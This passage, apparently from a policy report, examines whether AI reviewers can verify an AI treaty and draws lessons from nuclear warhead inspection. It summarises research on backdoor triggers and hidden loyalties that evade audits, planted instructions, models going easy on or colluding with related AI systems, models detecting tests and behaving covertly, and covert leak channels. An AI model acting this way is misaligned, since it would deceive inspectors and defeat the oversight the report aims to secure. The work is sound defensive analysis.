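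### Planted triggers and hidden loyalties

Whoever trains the reviewer could plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave abnormally only when a particular phrase or pattern, called the trigger, appears. A reviewer with a backdoor might catch every test violation but report nothing whenever a file contains a particular five-word sequence. Testing its behaviour would almost never reveal this, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 such sequences.

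Researchers have therefore tried to find triggers by examining the model itself. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner that looks for memorised training examples detected 36 of 41 models with simple backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The models had at most 14 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier system has.

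These methods also work less well when the attacker knows about them. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 cases from the weights of two small models, without running the models. The method recovered 0 of 16 when the attacker had adapted to the test, as a state that planted a trigger in a verifying system would.

Another option is to monitor the reviewer's internal activity and flag anything unusual. Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen triggered input above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well, but the methods that monitor internal activity had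 more difficulty with a trigger that depended on context.

A hidden loyalty is broader than a trigger because the model favours one party in many situations, so there may be no single phrase to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of the relevant conversations and otherwise behaved normally. Testers tried five kinds of questioning and found nothing, even when they knew what sort of user would set off the behaviour. Once they knew which politician the model favoured, the best result for any technique on any model was 17%.

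Treaty inspectors would start with an advantage, because a disloyal reviewer would most likely favour one of two known states. They could give the reviewer the same file twice, attributed once to each state, and compare the verdicts. They could also try to remove signs of origin, although the language of the comments or the style of the code might still reveal it. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that knowing the favoured party helps testers only modestly unless they also guess when the loyalty takes effect.

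Automated investigators do somewhat better. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, all trained not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary questioning and 58.0% with the best tool, which generates many varied prompts. Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse than that one. On the models trained hardest to conceal their behaviour, the average across tools was 22.2%. All of these behaviours came from brief additional training, which may leave clearer traces than a loyalty that a state built in from the start.

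Screening the training data worked better in Lamerton and Roger's tests. An AI monitor rated 100 random samples from each training set for suspiciousness. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven highest-rated samples were poisoned. At about 3%, one of the three highest-rated samples was. These numbers are small, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to make poisoned data look harmless. Still, the result is a reason for both sides to watch the reviewer's training from the start rather than examine the reviewer afterwards. Commitments and recomputation, which help show what an inspected party trained, could do the same for the verifying system.

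### Reviewers that go easy on other AI systems

A laboratory bound by the treaty will probably use AI systems to write much of its code, so the AI reviewer may be judging the work of a copy of itself or a closely related model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate actions as safer and more correct when they attribute those actions to themselves. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites evidence that models favor their own work even when grading it against objective criteria, and that using a panel of judges reduces this preference but doesn't remove it.

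These studies measured leniency. Deliberate collusion, in which two systems coordinate to hide a violation, would be harder to detect, and the systems might not need to exchange messages if each could recognise the other's work. Inspectors can test for both leniency and collusion by giving the reviewer equivalent violations written by its own model, by other models and by people. If the reviewer misses 5% of the violations written by people and 15% of those written by its own model, inspectors would need about 140 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could reduce the risk by choosing a reviewer unrelated to the laboratory's systems, but they would need to know which systems the laboratory uses.

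### Models that can tell they are being tested

All of these tests assume that the reviewer behaves in an inspection as it did in the test. A model's ability to tell tests from real use is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records into tests and real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. A question wording that revealed this ability in one model could fail to reveal it in another, so a fixed questionnaire may underestimate it.

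Counting how often a model mentions that it might be in a test is a worse measure of its awareness than asking it afterwards. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models, so counting only those would have made the newer model seem less aware.

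It is less clear whether this awareness changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another, on open-weight reasoning models, in which the effects were small at most. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

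An AI reviewer used in treaty inspections should have fewer clues that it is being tested than a general-purpose assistant has, because it always runs in the same sealed machine, with the same prompt and the same few permitted answers. Inspectors could test it by mixing cases with known answers into its ordinary work. Making these cases realistic would be difficult, since nobody outside a frontier laboratory knows exactly what its code looks like. Each state might have to prepare altered versions of its own code for use inside the machine, which would give the state some knowledge of the test.

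### When a weaker system is enough

Whether verification needs a frontier model depends on the task. The random forest that Rahman and Tajdari trained on chip telemetry receives 166 numbers for each window. Nobody can plant an instruction in its input, because it does not process language, and it cannot recognise a test. Both sides could retrain it from the same data and settings and check that they get identical trees. Someone could still plant a trigger in the training data, but both sides can examine a few thousand labelled recordings much more thoroughly than the text used to train a language model. An evader could disguise the workload, and a stronger AI might help find a good disguise, but the chips still have to carry out the training.

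Judging new research is very different, because the inspected party may have the more capable AI and can use it to write the code that the reviewer reads. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker systems supervise stronger ones in four games and expressed the gap in ability in Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players. With a 400-point gap, the stronger player should score about 91% in direct contests. Engels also studied a scheme in which each supervised model goes on to supervise a stronger one. Across a 400-point gap, the scheme's estimated success rate was 51.7% in debates but only 10.0% with backdoored code, the game closest to a treaty inspection. The verifying party might not know how large the gap is, since Scher notes that researchers cannot currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

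Competence favours a large reviewer, but most of the other demands seem to favour a small one. In *INFUSE*, planted instructions succeeded 8.4% of the time against GPT-5-Nano and 26.3% of the time against the larger GPT-5, although a weak model may sometimes resist only because it fails to carry out the instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was among the worst at recognising tests in *EvalDetectBench*. Researchers have demonstrated working trigger scanners only on small models, which also fit more easily inside a sealed machine.

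Negotiators can ease this conflict by changing what the reviewer has to decide. Scher suggests a list of approved models for monitored chips because it is so hard to show that an unlisted model lacks a dangerous ability. The same reasoning could apply to training code. A reviewer would check whether a program matches a method on an agreed list, which is closer to comparison than to judging novelty, and would send everything else to inspectors. This would burden honest laboratories, since every harmless new idea would trigger a review. A much stronger system might also be able to disguise a new method as a listed one.

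### Publishing the verifier's weights

Both sides would want to examine the reviewer before trusting it, and most methods for finding triggers require access to its weights. A signed hash proves little to a side that has never seen the model, and Shumailov and colleagues say that remote attestation is impractical, and perhaps impossible, unless the parties can see the model and the software around it.

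The same openness helps an evader, because open models let an adversary prepare misleading inputs offline, as Shumailov and colleagues warn. *When AI Agrees Too Much* describes how an evader can easily try many versions against a private copy, while the reviewer sees only the final one. In an agreement between two rivals, sharing the weights only with the parties does not solve this, because each state is also an inspected party.

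Keeping the model's weights secret also creates problems. If one state holds the weights, the other has to accept verdicts from a model it cannot examine. If a company or neutral body holds them, a state may steal them, and Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state. An undetected theft would be worst, because the evader could practise against the model while the verifying party still relied on its secrecy. Cryptographers avoid this problem by publishing the algorithm and keeping secret only a short key that they can replace, but a language model has no equivalent key.

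How much publishing a verifier weakens it depends on the kind of verifier. The detection rate of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier fell by only about three percentage points when they included disguises whose designers had studied it, so publishing a classifier of this kind seems clearly right. For a language model, the evidence is against publication. Khilar's result suggests that open weights may not expose a careful attacker's trigger, and the studies of planted instructions suggest that practising against a model reliably helps an evader. Publication may still be necessary, because neither state is likely to accept a model it has not seen, but negotiators should then assume that the inspected party has practised evading it.

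### Secret tests, several verifiers and frequent replacement

Keeping the test cases secret prevents a developer from training the reviewer to pass them. Each side could write half of the cases and reveal them only when the test begins. Secrecy works well for testing competence, since the reviewer has to handle unfamiliar material. It is much less useful for testing resistance to manipulation, because a secret set contains only the attacks its writers thought of. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defence have easily beaten some defences that had perfect scores on earlier tests. Each test also exposes some of the cases, so inspectors would have to keep writing new ones.

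Using several verifiers helps if the same trick does not fool all of them. If a file made to deceive had an independent 10% chance of fooling each of three reviewers, it would get past all three about once in a thousand tries. Shared mistakes reduce this benefit. The contest results suggest that models share some weaknesses but not all. Some strategies worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, but the organisers published 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen, an open Chinese model, and failed against every closed model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports, as Kim and colleagues do, that more capable models share more mistakes, so the benefit of using several verifiers may shrink as models improve.

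The verifying party could make better use of several verifiers by waiting until the inspected party has committed to its files for an audit, then drawing one verifier at random from an approved set of, say, five. A file that fools two of the five would have a 60% chance of going to one it does not fool. Random selection also helps against a trigger, provided that different developers trained the five models and no single party planted a trigger in all of them.

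Replacing the verifying model often limits how long evaders can benefit from practising against one version, but it conflicts with the need for a stable system. *INFUSE* found that newer or more capable models were not consistently more robust, so inspectors would have to repeat every test after each replacement. The software around the model also affects robustness. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) found that planted test files succeeded against GPT-5.4 51.3% of the time in one coding product and 11.8% of the time in another. A certificate therefore has to cover the weights, the prompt and the surrounding software, and a change to any of them should cancel it.

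Negotiators would have to choose how often to replace the AI reviewer. If examining a new reviewer takes both sides three months and they replace it every six months, an evader with access to the weights during the examination gets nine months to practise against each version. Shorter examinations would reduce that time but leave more faults undiscovered. It would make most sense to rotate among reviewers that both sides have already examined.

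### What strict limits make unnecessary

Some requirements depend on the model's character, and others only on what it is able to do. A machine with no network connection, no memory between questions and only four permitted answers keeps nothing and reveals little, whatever the model's character. Even if one state had secretly trained the model to leak information, it could pass on at most two bits per answer. These limits depend on sound hardware and must also cover the timing of answers. Duddu and He's system allowed free text, so it had to rely on additional training and a second model to suppress leaks.

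The limits do little against a wrong verdict, because changing "true" to "false" takes a single answer that the rules allow.

| Demand | What current methods can certify | What limits on inputs and outputs add |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Error rates on cases like those in the test | Narrow questions make errors rarer |
| Resistance to misleading material | That known attacks fail | Numerical inputs exclude planted instructions; code and documents do not |
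| No loyalties or triggers | That simple triggers are absent from small models, if the attacker did not expect the test | Hiding the origin of a file blocks some loyalties |
| No retention or leaks | The maximum number of bits released, if the hardware is sound | They largely replace trust in the model |
| No shielding | The amount of leniency towards particular authors | They block messages between systems but not leniency |
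| Stability | That the model and software are identical to the approved ones | Nothing beyond what a hash already proves |

If the reviewer fails any of the demands that remain uncertified, it might clear a state that has broken the rules. The treaty can limit the damage by never letting a clean verdict exempt a job from random recomputation. As calculated earlier, re-running a small random sample of records would almost certainly expose a forbidden run of 10^26 operations, even if the evader had fully fooled the reviewer. But recomputation can't settle what a program is for, such as whether an honestly declared experiment tests a forbidden method. A ban on research would therefore depend much more on the reviewer than a limit on large training runs would.

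## What nuclear inspection taught about instruments that both sides must trust

Nobody has built an AI reviewer that two rival states both trust, but since the 1990s weapons scientists have been trying to build a much simpler instrument that both would trust. It would measure a nuclear warhead, or plutonium from one, and show a foreign inspector only whether the object is what its owner claims. Without such a check, a state could hand over a fake warhead for dismantling and keep the real one. The inspector would not see the measurements themselves, because they would reveal the warhead's design.

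Treaties have mostly worked around this problem. According to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017), agreements such as New START checked missiles and bombers instead of warheads. Inspectors have used radiation detectors for narrower tasks, such as telling banned missiles from permitted ones under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

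### Certification and authentication

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes the two assurances that such an instrument must provide. Certification assures the inspected party, or host, that the instrument does not reveal the host's secrets. Authentication assures the inspector that the instrument works as designed and that its readings are genuine. Authentication must be repeated at every inspection because the instrument will probably stay with the host in between.

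Each side has reason to distrust an instrument supplied by the other. The host may worry that a hidden memory chip in the inspector's instrument will store secret readings for the inspector to take home, and the inspector may worry that the host's instrument will show a green light whatever is in the container. Examining the instrument does not easily settle either worry. Vavrek and colleagues write that proving the absence of hidden functions, especially in software, is "exceedingly difficult, and may never be satisfactorily proven".

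Checks that reassure one side can alarm the other. The inspector wants to take the instrument home after use and dismantle it, but by then it may hold secret data from measuring a warhead. The host wants to keep it locked up between inspections, which would give the host time to alter it.

### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began designing a system for placing surplus weapons material under permanent international inspection. Converting the material to unclassified forms first could have taken decades, so they wanted inspectors to check it while its shape and composition were still secret. Shea (2001), who ran the project's office at the IAEA, writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the parties considered every possible measurement method and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors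 saw the raw data. They therefore put the measurements behind an information barrier.

The parties also chose something easier to verify. *The Trilateral Initiative*, a later account by Shea, lists four levels of ambition that they considered. They settled on the second, which was to accept secret forms of plutonium and uranium without trying to show that these were warhead parts. The third level would have confirmed that an object was a warhead of a particular model, but it raised much greater security concerns and required reference warheads that the IAEA could trust. To decide how many items to check, the parties assumed that a state might gain a strategic advantage by secretly taking back about 1% of the monitored stock. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing item in a large store, inspectors would have to measure about 300 containers.

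For plutonium, the instrument would answer three yes-or-no questions. Is plutonium present? Is there less than one part of the isotope plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, as in weapons material? Is the mass above an agreed minimum? (Isotopes are forms of an element whose atoms differ in mass.)

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) sets out the design. A gamma-ray detector would identify the isotopes, and a neutron counter would help determine the mass. The computers would have no hard drives. Their programs would be stored in memory that nobody could rewrite, and the secret readings in memory that loses its contents without power. The operator would have only a few switches. If anyone opened the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the security watchdog would cut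 the power, erasing the readings.

The design also gave the inspector a way to test the instrument. In open mode, used for unclassified plutonium, the inspector could see all the raw data. In secure mode, the inspector could see only the yes-or-no answers. Apart from the power supply, the measuring equipment had no connection to the circuits that controlled security, so it could not behave differently in the two modes. An inspector who had watched it work correctly in open mode would have good reason to trust its answers in secure mode.

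American laboratories built two prototypes, which they demonstrated in June 1999 and the following summer. Both had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. The faults took engineers a long time to track down because secure mode gave them no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested letting the host alone read error codes, over a one-way link that would prevent tampering. They also found it difficult to get test samples, because an inspector could not independently check a secret sample and the unclassified ones might be quite unlike the objects in the store.

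Authentication was still unsolved in 2001. The instrument had to be built in the country where inspectors would use it, and that country's security officials had to certify it. Shea wrote that the IAEA's usual authentication methods would not work under these requirements, and called authentication the agency's most challenging task.

The initiative ended in 2002 without an inspection. According to Shea, Russia and the United States had been close to agreeing on a model treaty text in November 2001, but the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested than their predecessors. The working group concluded in its final report that no technical problem would prevent inspections. That conclusion seems generous, given the state of authentication a year earlier. In a later conference abstract, Shea wrote that the new governments decided to "call it a success, and walk away". Scientists kept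 working on the instrument and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but by then no agreement required it.

### A detector that two countries designed together

In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, started designing an information barrier together. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) reports that each country built one prototype from the joint design. A detector measured the gamma rays from a sealed container, and the electronics turned on a green light if the gamma rays matched the declared material or a red one if they did not. The instrument then deleted its data.

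The prototypes used ordinary commercial parts in separate modules. The inspector could ask the host to swap any module, then take the removed one apart. Suppose the host has to bring ten copies of a module, and the inspector picks one at random to use and dismantles the other nine. If the host has rigged one copy, that copy has a one in ten chance of being the one in use. If the host has rigged two, the inspector is certain to find at least one. The weak point was the module that processed the secret data, because the inspector could not examine it after use.

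Britain and Norway tested the prototypes in June 2009, in an exercise involving two fictional states. Norway played the nuclear power and Britain the inspector, partly to avoid spreading weapons knowledge. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt-60 instead of plutonium. Both prototypes worked, but the inspectors skipped authentication, the most difficult problem, even though the host supplied all the equipment for the secure area and its staff took the measurements.

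*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports on the work that followed, including a second exercise in 2010 in which the host refused to explain how its containers were built and gave few details of the building. The inspectors could not judge how well their seals would hold or whether the host could fool the detector. Even a perfect instrument would not have helped them much, because they knew too little about its surroundings.

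The team tested the instrument on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, improved it, and tested it on standard samples in 2014. The team also wrote the software in both Ada and assembly code to see which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy for people to read but relies on another program, a compiler, to translate it for the machine. Assembly code is much closer to the machine's own instructions. Even after eight years, the two governments described the instrument as a research tool and said several factors would make it difficult to use in real inspections.

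Their paper also separates trust from confidence. Trust is a belief about the other side's intentions, and confidence is a judgement based on evidence. Two states may trust each other and still be unable to detect cheating, or distrust each other and be quite sure they would detect it. Norway and the United Kingdom conclude that verification has to produce high confidence regardless of how much the states trust each other.

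### Attributes or a reference object

Both projects checked attributes, which are agreed properties such as a minimum mass of plutonium. This method needs no secret object for comparison, but Glaser and colleagues point out that the host knows exactly how much it can change and still pass. If the minimum were 2 kilograms and an object contained 4, the host could remove almost half the plutonium without failing the check. Vavrek and colleagues add that the attributes may be secret, and that a fake warhead might have all of them.

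The alternative is to compare each object with a reference object, or template, that both sides accept as genuine. This can detect any significant difference without anyone having to define a warhead. The difficulty is finding a genuine reference. Under one proposal, inspectors would make an unannounced visit to a launch site and choose a warhead at random from a missile on active duty. Vavrek and colleagues still call the problem an open question, because a complete answer depends on classified knowledge of how a state handles its warheads.

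### Measuring without learning anything

An information barrier records secret data and is meant to keep it hidden, but Glaser and colleagues proposed never recording the secret, by adapting the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. In their illustration, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them. If the buckets in each pair match, those in the tenth very probably do too. Alice then pours one bag into each of the last two buckets, and Bob checks that the totals are equal. He can't work out how many marbles the bags held because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets.

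In the warhead version, neutrons pass through the object and leave a count in each of the detectors behind it. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each detector with the count that would complement a genuine warhead:

final count = preload + neutrons through the object = N_max

N_max is the count that each detector would show with no object in the way. Suppose it is 1,200 and a genuine warhead lets 700 neutrons register in a particular detector. The host preloads that detector with the difference, 500, and every other detector with its own difference. A genuine warhead then gives about 1,200 in every detector, so the inspector sees a flat image that contains no information. A fake that lets 800 neutrons through to the first detector gives 1,300 there, which is well outside the random variation of about 35.

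The host might preload the detectors to match a fake, so the inspector decides at random which preloaded set goes with which object. Suppose there are n objects, of which one is the genuine reference and the rest are fakes, and a mismatched object has a probability β of passing by chance. The host's best strategy then succeeds with probability

P = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)β

With ten objects and β = 0.1, a cheating host has a 19% chance of going undetected, and a second independent round reduces this to about 4%. A mismatch also leaves a pattern in the detectors, so a cheating host risks exposing its own secrets.

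The 2012 paper tested the idea in simulations. The same team's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), published in *Nature*, used calculations to show that the method could detect missing material and reveal nothing else. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reported the first experiment, which used steel and aluminium cubes as stand-ins for warheads. The detectors formed bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they had no electronics for either side to tamper with. An object identical to the reference gave the expected flat result, and three of the four fakes were clearly different. The fourth, in which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was harder to distinguish, and Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter test or more repetitions for differences that small. The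 experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

Vavrek and colleagues identify a weakness in the original version: fast neutrons do not distinguish between isotopes, so a host might replace weapons-grade plutonium with a cheaper grade. Their method, which they tested at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a beam of high-energy photons. Each isotope absorbs photons of particular energies, so the beam leaving the object carries a signature of its composition. The beam then hits a foil that also contains these isotopes, in amounts the host keeps secret. The inspector sees only the combined effect of object and foil, which should be the same for the reference and every genuine warhead. In the experiment, the method distinguished uranium from a lead fake with nearly the same mass per unit area.

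This method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the combined readings. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a later experiment with the same limitation, in which the inspector can learn at most the combined mass of the object and a secret filter. According to the paper's calculations, a filter with 1 to 2 kilograms of plutonium would make that total useless to a spy. No treaty has adopted any of these methods.

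### Who does the inspecting

A joint instrument would be unusual, because states in two-party treaties have nearly always inspected each other. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) analyses a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015.

| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
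|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 | About 20 |
| An international body | 3 | About 18 |
| Total | 61 | 38 |

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), which counts 33 treaties in the same data, gives a practical explanation. Two states can manage mutual inspections, but a large group would struggle to coordinate hundreds of them. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. All ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with national technical means are also in bilateral treaties.

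International bodies matter more when one state suspects another. They conduct 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data but run only 21% of all mechanisms. The sample is small, though, and the data covers what treaties allow, which may differ from what happened. It also doesn't show who built the instruments.

### What carries over to AI and what does not

Several of these ideas apply to AI reviewers almost unchanged. The sealed reviewers described earlier also give narrow answers and erase their memory. Random selection limits cheating by whoever prepares the detector module or the AI reviewer. The separation between open and secure modes may be the most useful idea. If a reviewer runs with the same prompt and hardware on public and secret code, and nothing outside the files reveals which kind it is reading, inspectors can check its reasoning on the public code and have some basis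 for believing its verdicts alone on the secret code. The files themselves may still reveal which kind they are, a problem neutron counters don't have. The faults in the American prototypes are also a warning that a reviewer limited to a few answers will be difficult to repair.

Comparing an item with a reference to check that the two are identical works better for software than for warheads, because inspectors can compare hashes instead of using neutrons or secret foils. But hashes don't show how similar two different models are, and there is no reference for a newly invented training method.

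Attributes can also be used to verify AI agreements, with the same main weakness. A limit of 10^26 operations is as precise as a minimum mass of plutonium, but an operator who knows the limit can stop just below it. Other attributes would be much harder to agree on. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas chemical inspectors check whether a substance is present.

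Warheads also change less than AI systems do. Plutonium-239 emits gamma rays at the same energies today as it did in 1996, but developers keep changing their software, models and training methods. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely hold. The Trilateral experts had been meeting for four years when they described their design in 2001, and four years is long enough for two to eight of those cycles.

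The largest difference between nuclear detectors and AI verifiers is how fully each side can examine them. Vavrek and colleagues' analysis fits 26 numbers to each spectrum, each with a plain meaning such as the height or width of a peak, and an expert from either country can check them all. Even the small language models in Duddu and He's sealed system have 7 to 9 billion weights, and nobody can say what most of them do individually. The material a language model inspects can also contain text telling it to report compliance, a risk that doesn't arise with a plutonium sample.

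People who could examine such a model are also expensive. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

The telemetry classifier is the verifying system proposed for AI that most resembles the plutonium detector, since it takes physical readings and is small enough for both sides to rebuild. But training and inference have no fixed signatures like those of isotopes, so an operator can disguise one as the other. The plutonium detector took about twelve years to get from the first expert meetings to the 2009 demonstration, even though the isotopic signatures it measured do not change.

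## Whether rival states would accept the same verifier

Weapons scientists spent years on a single detector that two governments could both trust. States that want AI systems to check an agreement have more options, because they can easily copy software and records. Each state could run its own verifier on the same records, or both could approve one open model. They could also have a neutral body do the checking, or build and guard a data centre together. These arrangements differ in whose chips, code and model each side has to trust, and in what happens when verdicts conflict.

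Suppose the United States and China have signed the reference rule, and American inspectors want to know whether a job at a declared Chinese site continued an earlier training run. Chinese inspectors will ask the same about American sites, so neither government can demand an arrangement it would refuse at its own sites.

### Each side runs its own verifier

The operator commits to its records, and each state gives the same records to its own verifier. Each state relies on chips, code and a model it chose itself. If the operator is Chinese, sending the records to Washington would hand over China's training code, so the American machine has to be installed where the records are kept and stay there.

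Cankaya's draft design for monitoring data centres, nicknamed the Glass Perimeter, assumes that rivals will allow physical inspection but will probably never agree on a chip that both trust. Such distrust is reasonable, because researchers have shown that a factory can plant a fault by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding a circuit or altering the layout, and an optical inspection would miss it. The design therefore keeps the two sides' electronics apart and passes messages between them only as light, using pulsed LEDs, photosensors and optical splitters.

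The records come from the traffic fingerprints described earlier. For a random sample of outputs, the operator puts the inputs and the model's weights into a sealed room inside the data centre. Two computers there, one from each side, re-run the job and compare the result with the fingerprint. The verifying side's computer can also perform any analysis of the material, such as running a language model over it. Only a signed message stating that the job was permitted and that the result matched may leave the room, and the operator sees it first.

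The operator must still ensure that the message carries nothing else. Some signature methods allow many valid signatures for the same text, and a hostile computer could hide data in its choice among them, so the two sides would need a method that allows only one signature per text. The computer could also send information through false alarms. If it makes 10,000 checks a day and reports one false failure, the position of that failure conveys about 13 bits. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over a billion years, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take less than three weeks. The operator would at least see that something was wrong, because its own computer would pass the same job.

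According to the proposal's arithmetic, 300 clean checks a day give 95% confidence that less than 1% of the traffic breaks the rules, and 10,000 checks lower that limit to 0.03%. One per cent of a site with 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, which would take eight years to complete the reference run. But the sample covers only outgoing traffic, so the verifying party would still need the separate check on total computing mentioned earlier.

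Cankaya designed the scheme mainly for inference, where each output has a clear input. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results constantly, so replaying a segment could require the whole data centre. Some training methods have groups of chips work separately for long stretches, which might let inspectors replay one group's share if the calculation repeats exactly. This is still speculative, and nobody has assembled the complete system even for inference.

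Two different models will sometimes disagree even when neither has been rigged. If each wrongly flags 3% of permitted jobs and their errors are independent, they will disagree about 58 of every 1,000 permitted jobs. The treaty's rule for handling disagreements matters more than the models' accuracy. If an alarm requires both verifiers to flag a job, the inspected state can block every alarm by tuning its own verifier to find nothing. If one verifier is enough, the verifying state can harass its rival with false alarms. The two sides could measure the normal rate of disagreement on test jobs beforehand and treat a much higher rate on real jobs as a warning of possible rigging.

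The Glass Perimeter proposal suggests settling individual disputes with either a third computer in the sealed room, run by a neutral party, or a visit by human inspectors. The neutral computer would have the deciding vote in every dispute, so states that chose this arrangement to avoid trusting outsiders would still have to trust one in the hardest cases. Recomputation is a better tie-breaker where it can answer the question.

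### One open model that both approve

The two states could instead agree on one model, prompt and set of software, fix them with a hash, and each run a copy on its own chips. The two copies should give the same verdict on the same files. A difference would then point to faulty or altered hardware, which is easier to investigate than a difference of judgement.

This works only if both sides' chips give the same result, and the two countries may soon use very different ones. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a "paucity" of Chinese orders for NVIDIA's H200, which he attributes to China building its own chips. Different chips round numbers differently, but these small deviations would seldom change a one-word verdict unless the model is nearly undecided. Those cases are the most likely to cause a dispute. A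 version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers would avoid the problem, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

It is harder to settle whose model to use. Dong (2026) writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, while Washington gets little reassurance from a safety pledge that no outsider can check. Publishing the weights would partly answer Beijing's complaint, but current methods cannot rule out that whoever trained the model planted a hidden trigger in it.

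The two states could train the model together, screening the data and committing to each step. A run of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the reference limit, takes 10,000 H100s about three days, so each side could repeat the whole run. Repeats on different chips would match only approximately, which leaves a little room for tampering, but far less than there would be if one state accepted a finished model from the other.

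Joint approval of code has at least one precedent. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Both sides inspected the code before it ran, and a treaty inspection could copy this step. But the participants were a British government body and an American company that wanted the exercise to succeed, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how well the arrangement would work between states that expect each other to attack the hardware.

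If both states use the same model, they also share its flaws. A state that discovers how to fool the model can report the flaw to protect itself from cheating by its rival, or keep quiet and exploit the flaw. The state more tempted to cheat has less reason to report. Each side could therefore run a private second model alongside the shared one, as long as the private model's alarms could only trigger recomputation and never an accusation.

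### A neutral body runs the verifier

Under this arrangement, both states must trust the body's staff, its computers and its choice of model. They would receive only one verdict, so they could not compare results, and a government that disliked the verdict could only appeal or attack the body's competence. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the War on the Rocks essay that examines the reference rule, proposes a version governed jointly by the two states. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, warns that expert panels cannot create shared assurance unless both sides trust how the panels keep information and describe their results.

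States have rarely chosen outsiders for two-party agreements, as the Uppsala data showed, and current politics also works against doing so. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (His administration calls AI "superintelligence", or SI.) China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and backs two United Nations initiatives, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), but that doesn't mean it would admit the new organisation's inspectors to its laboratories.

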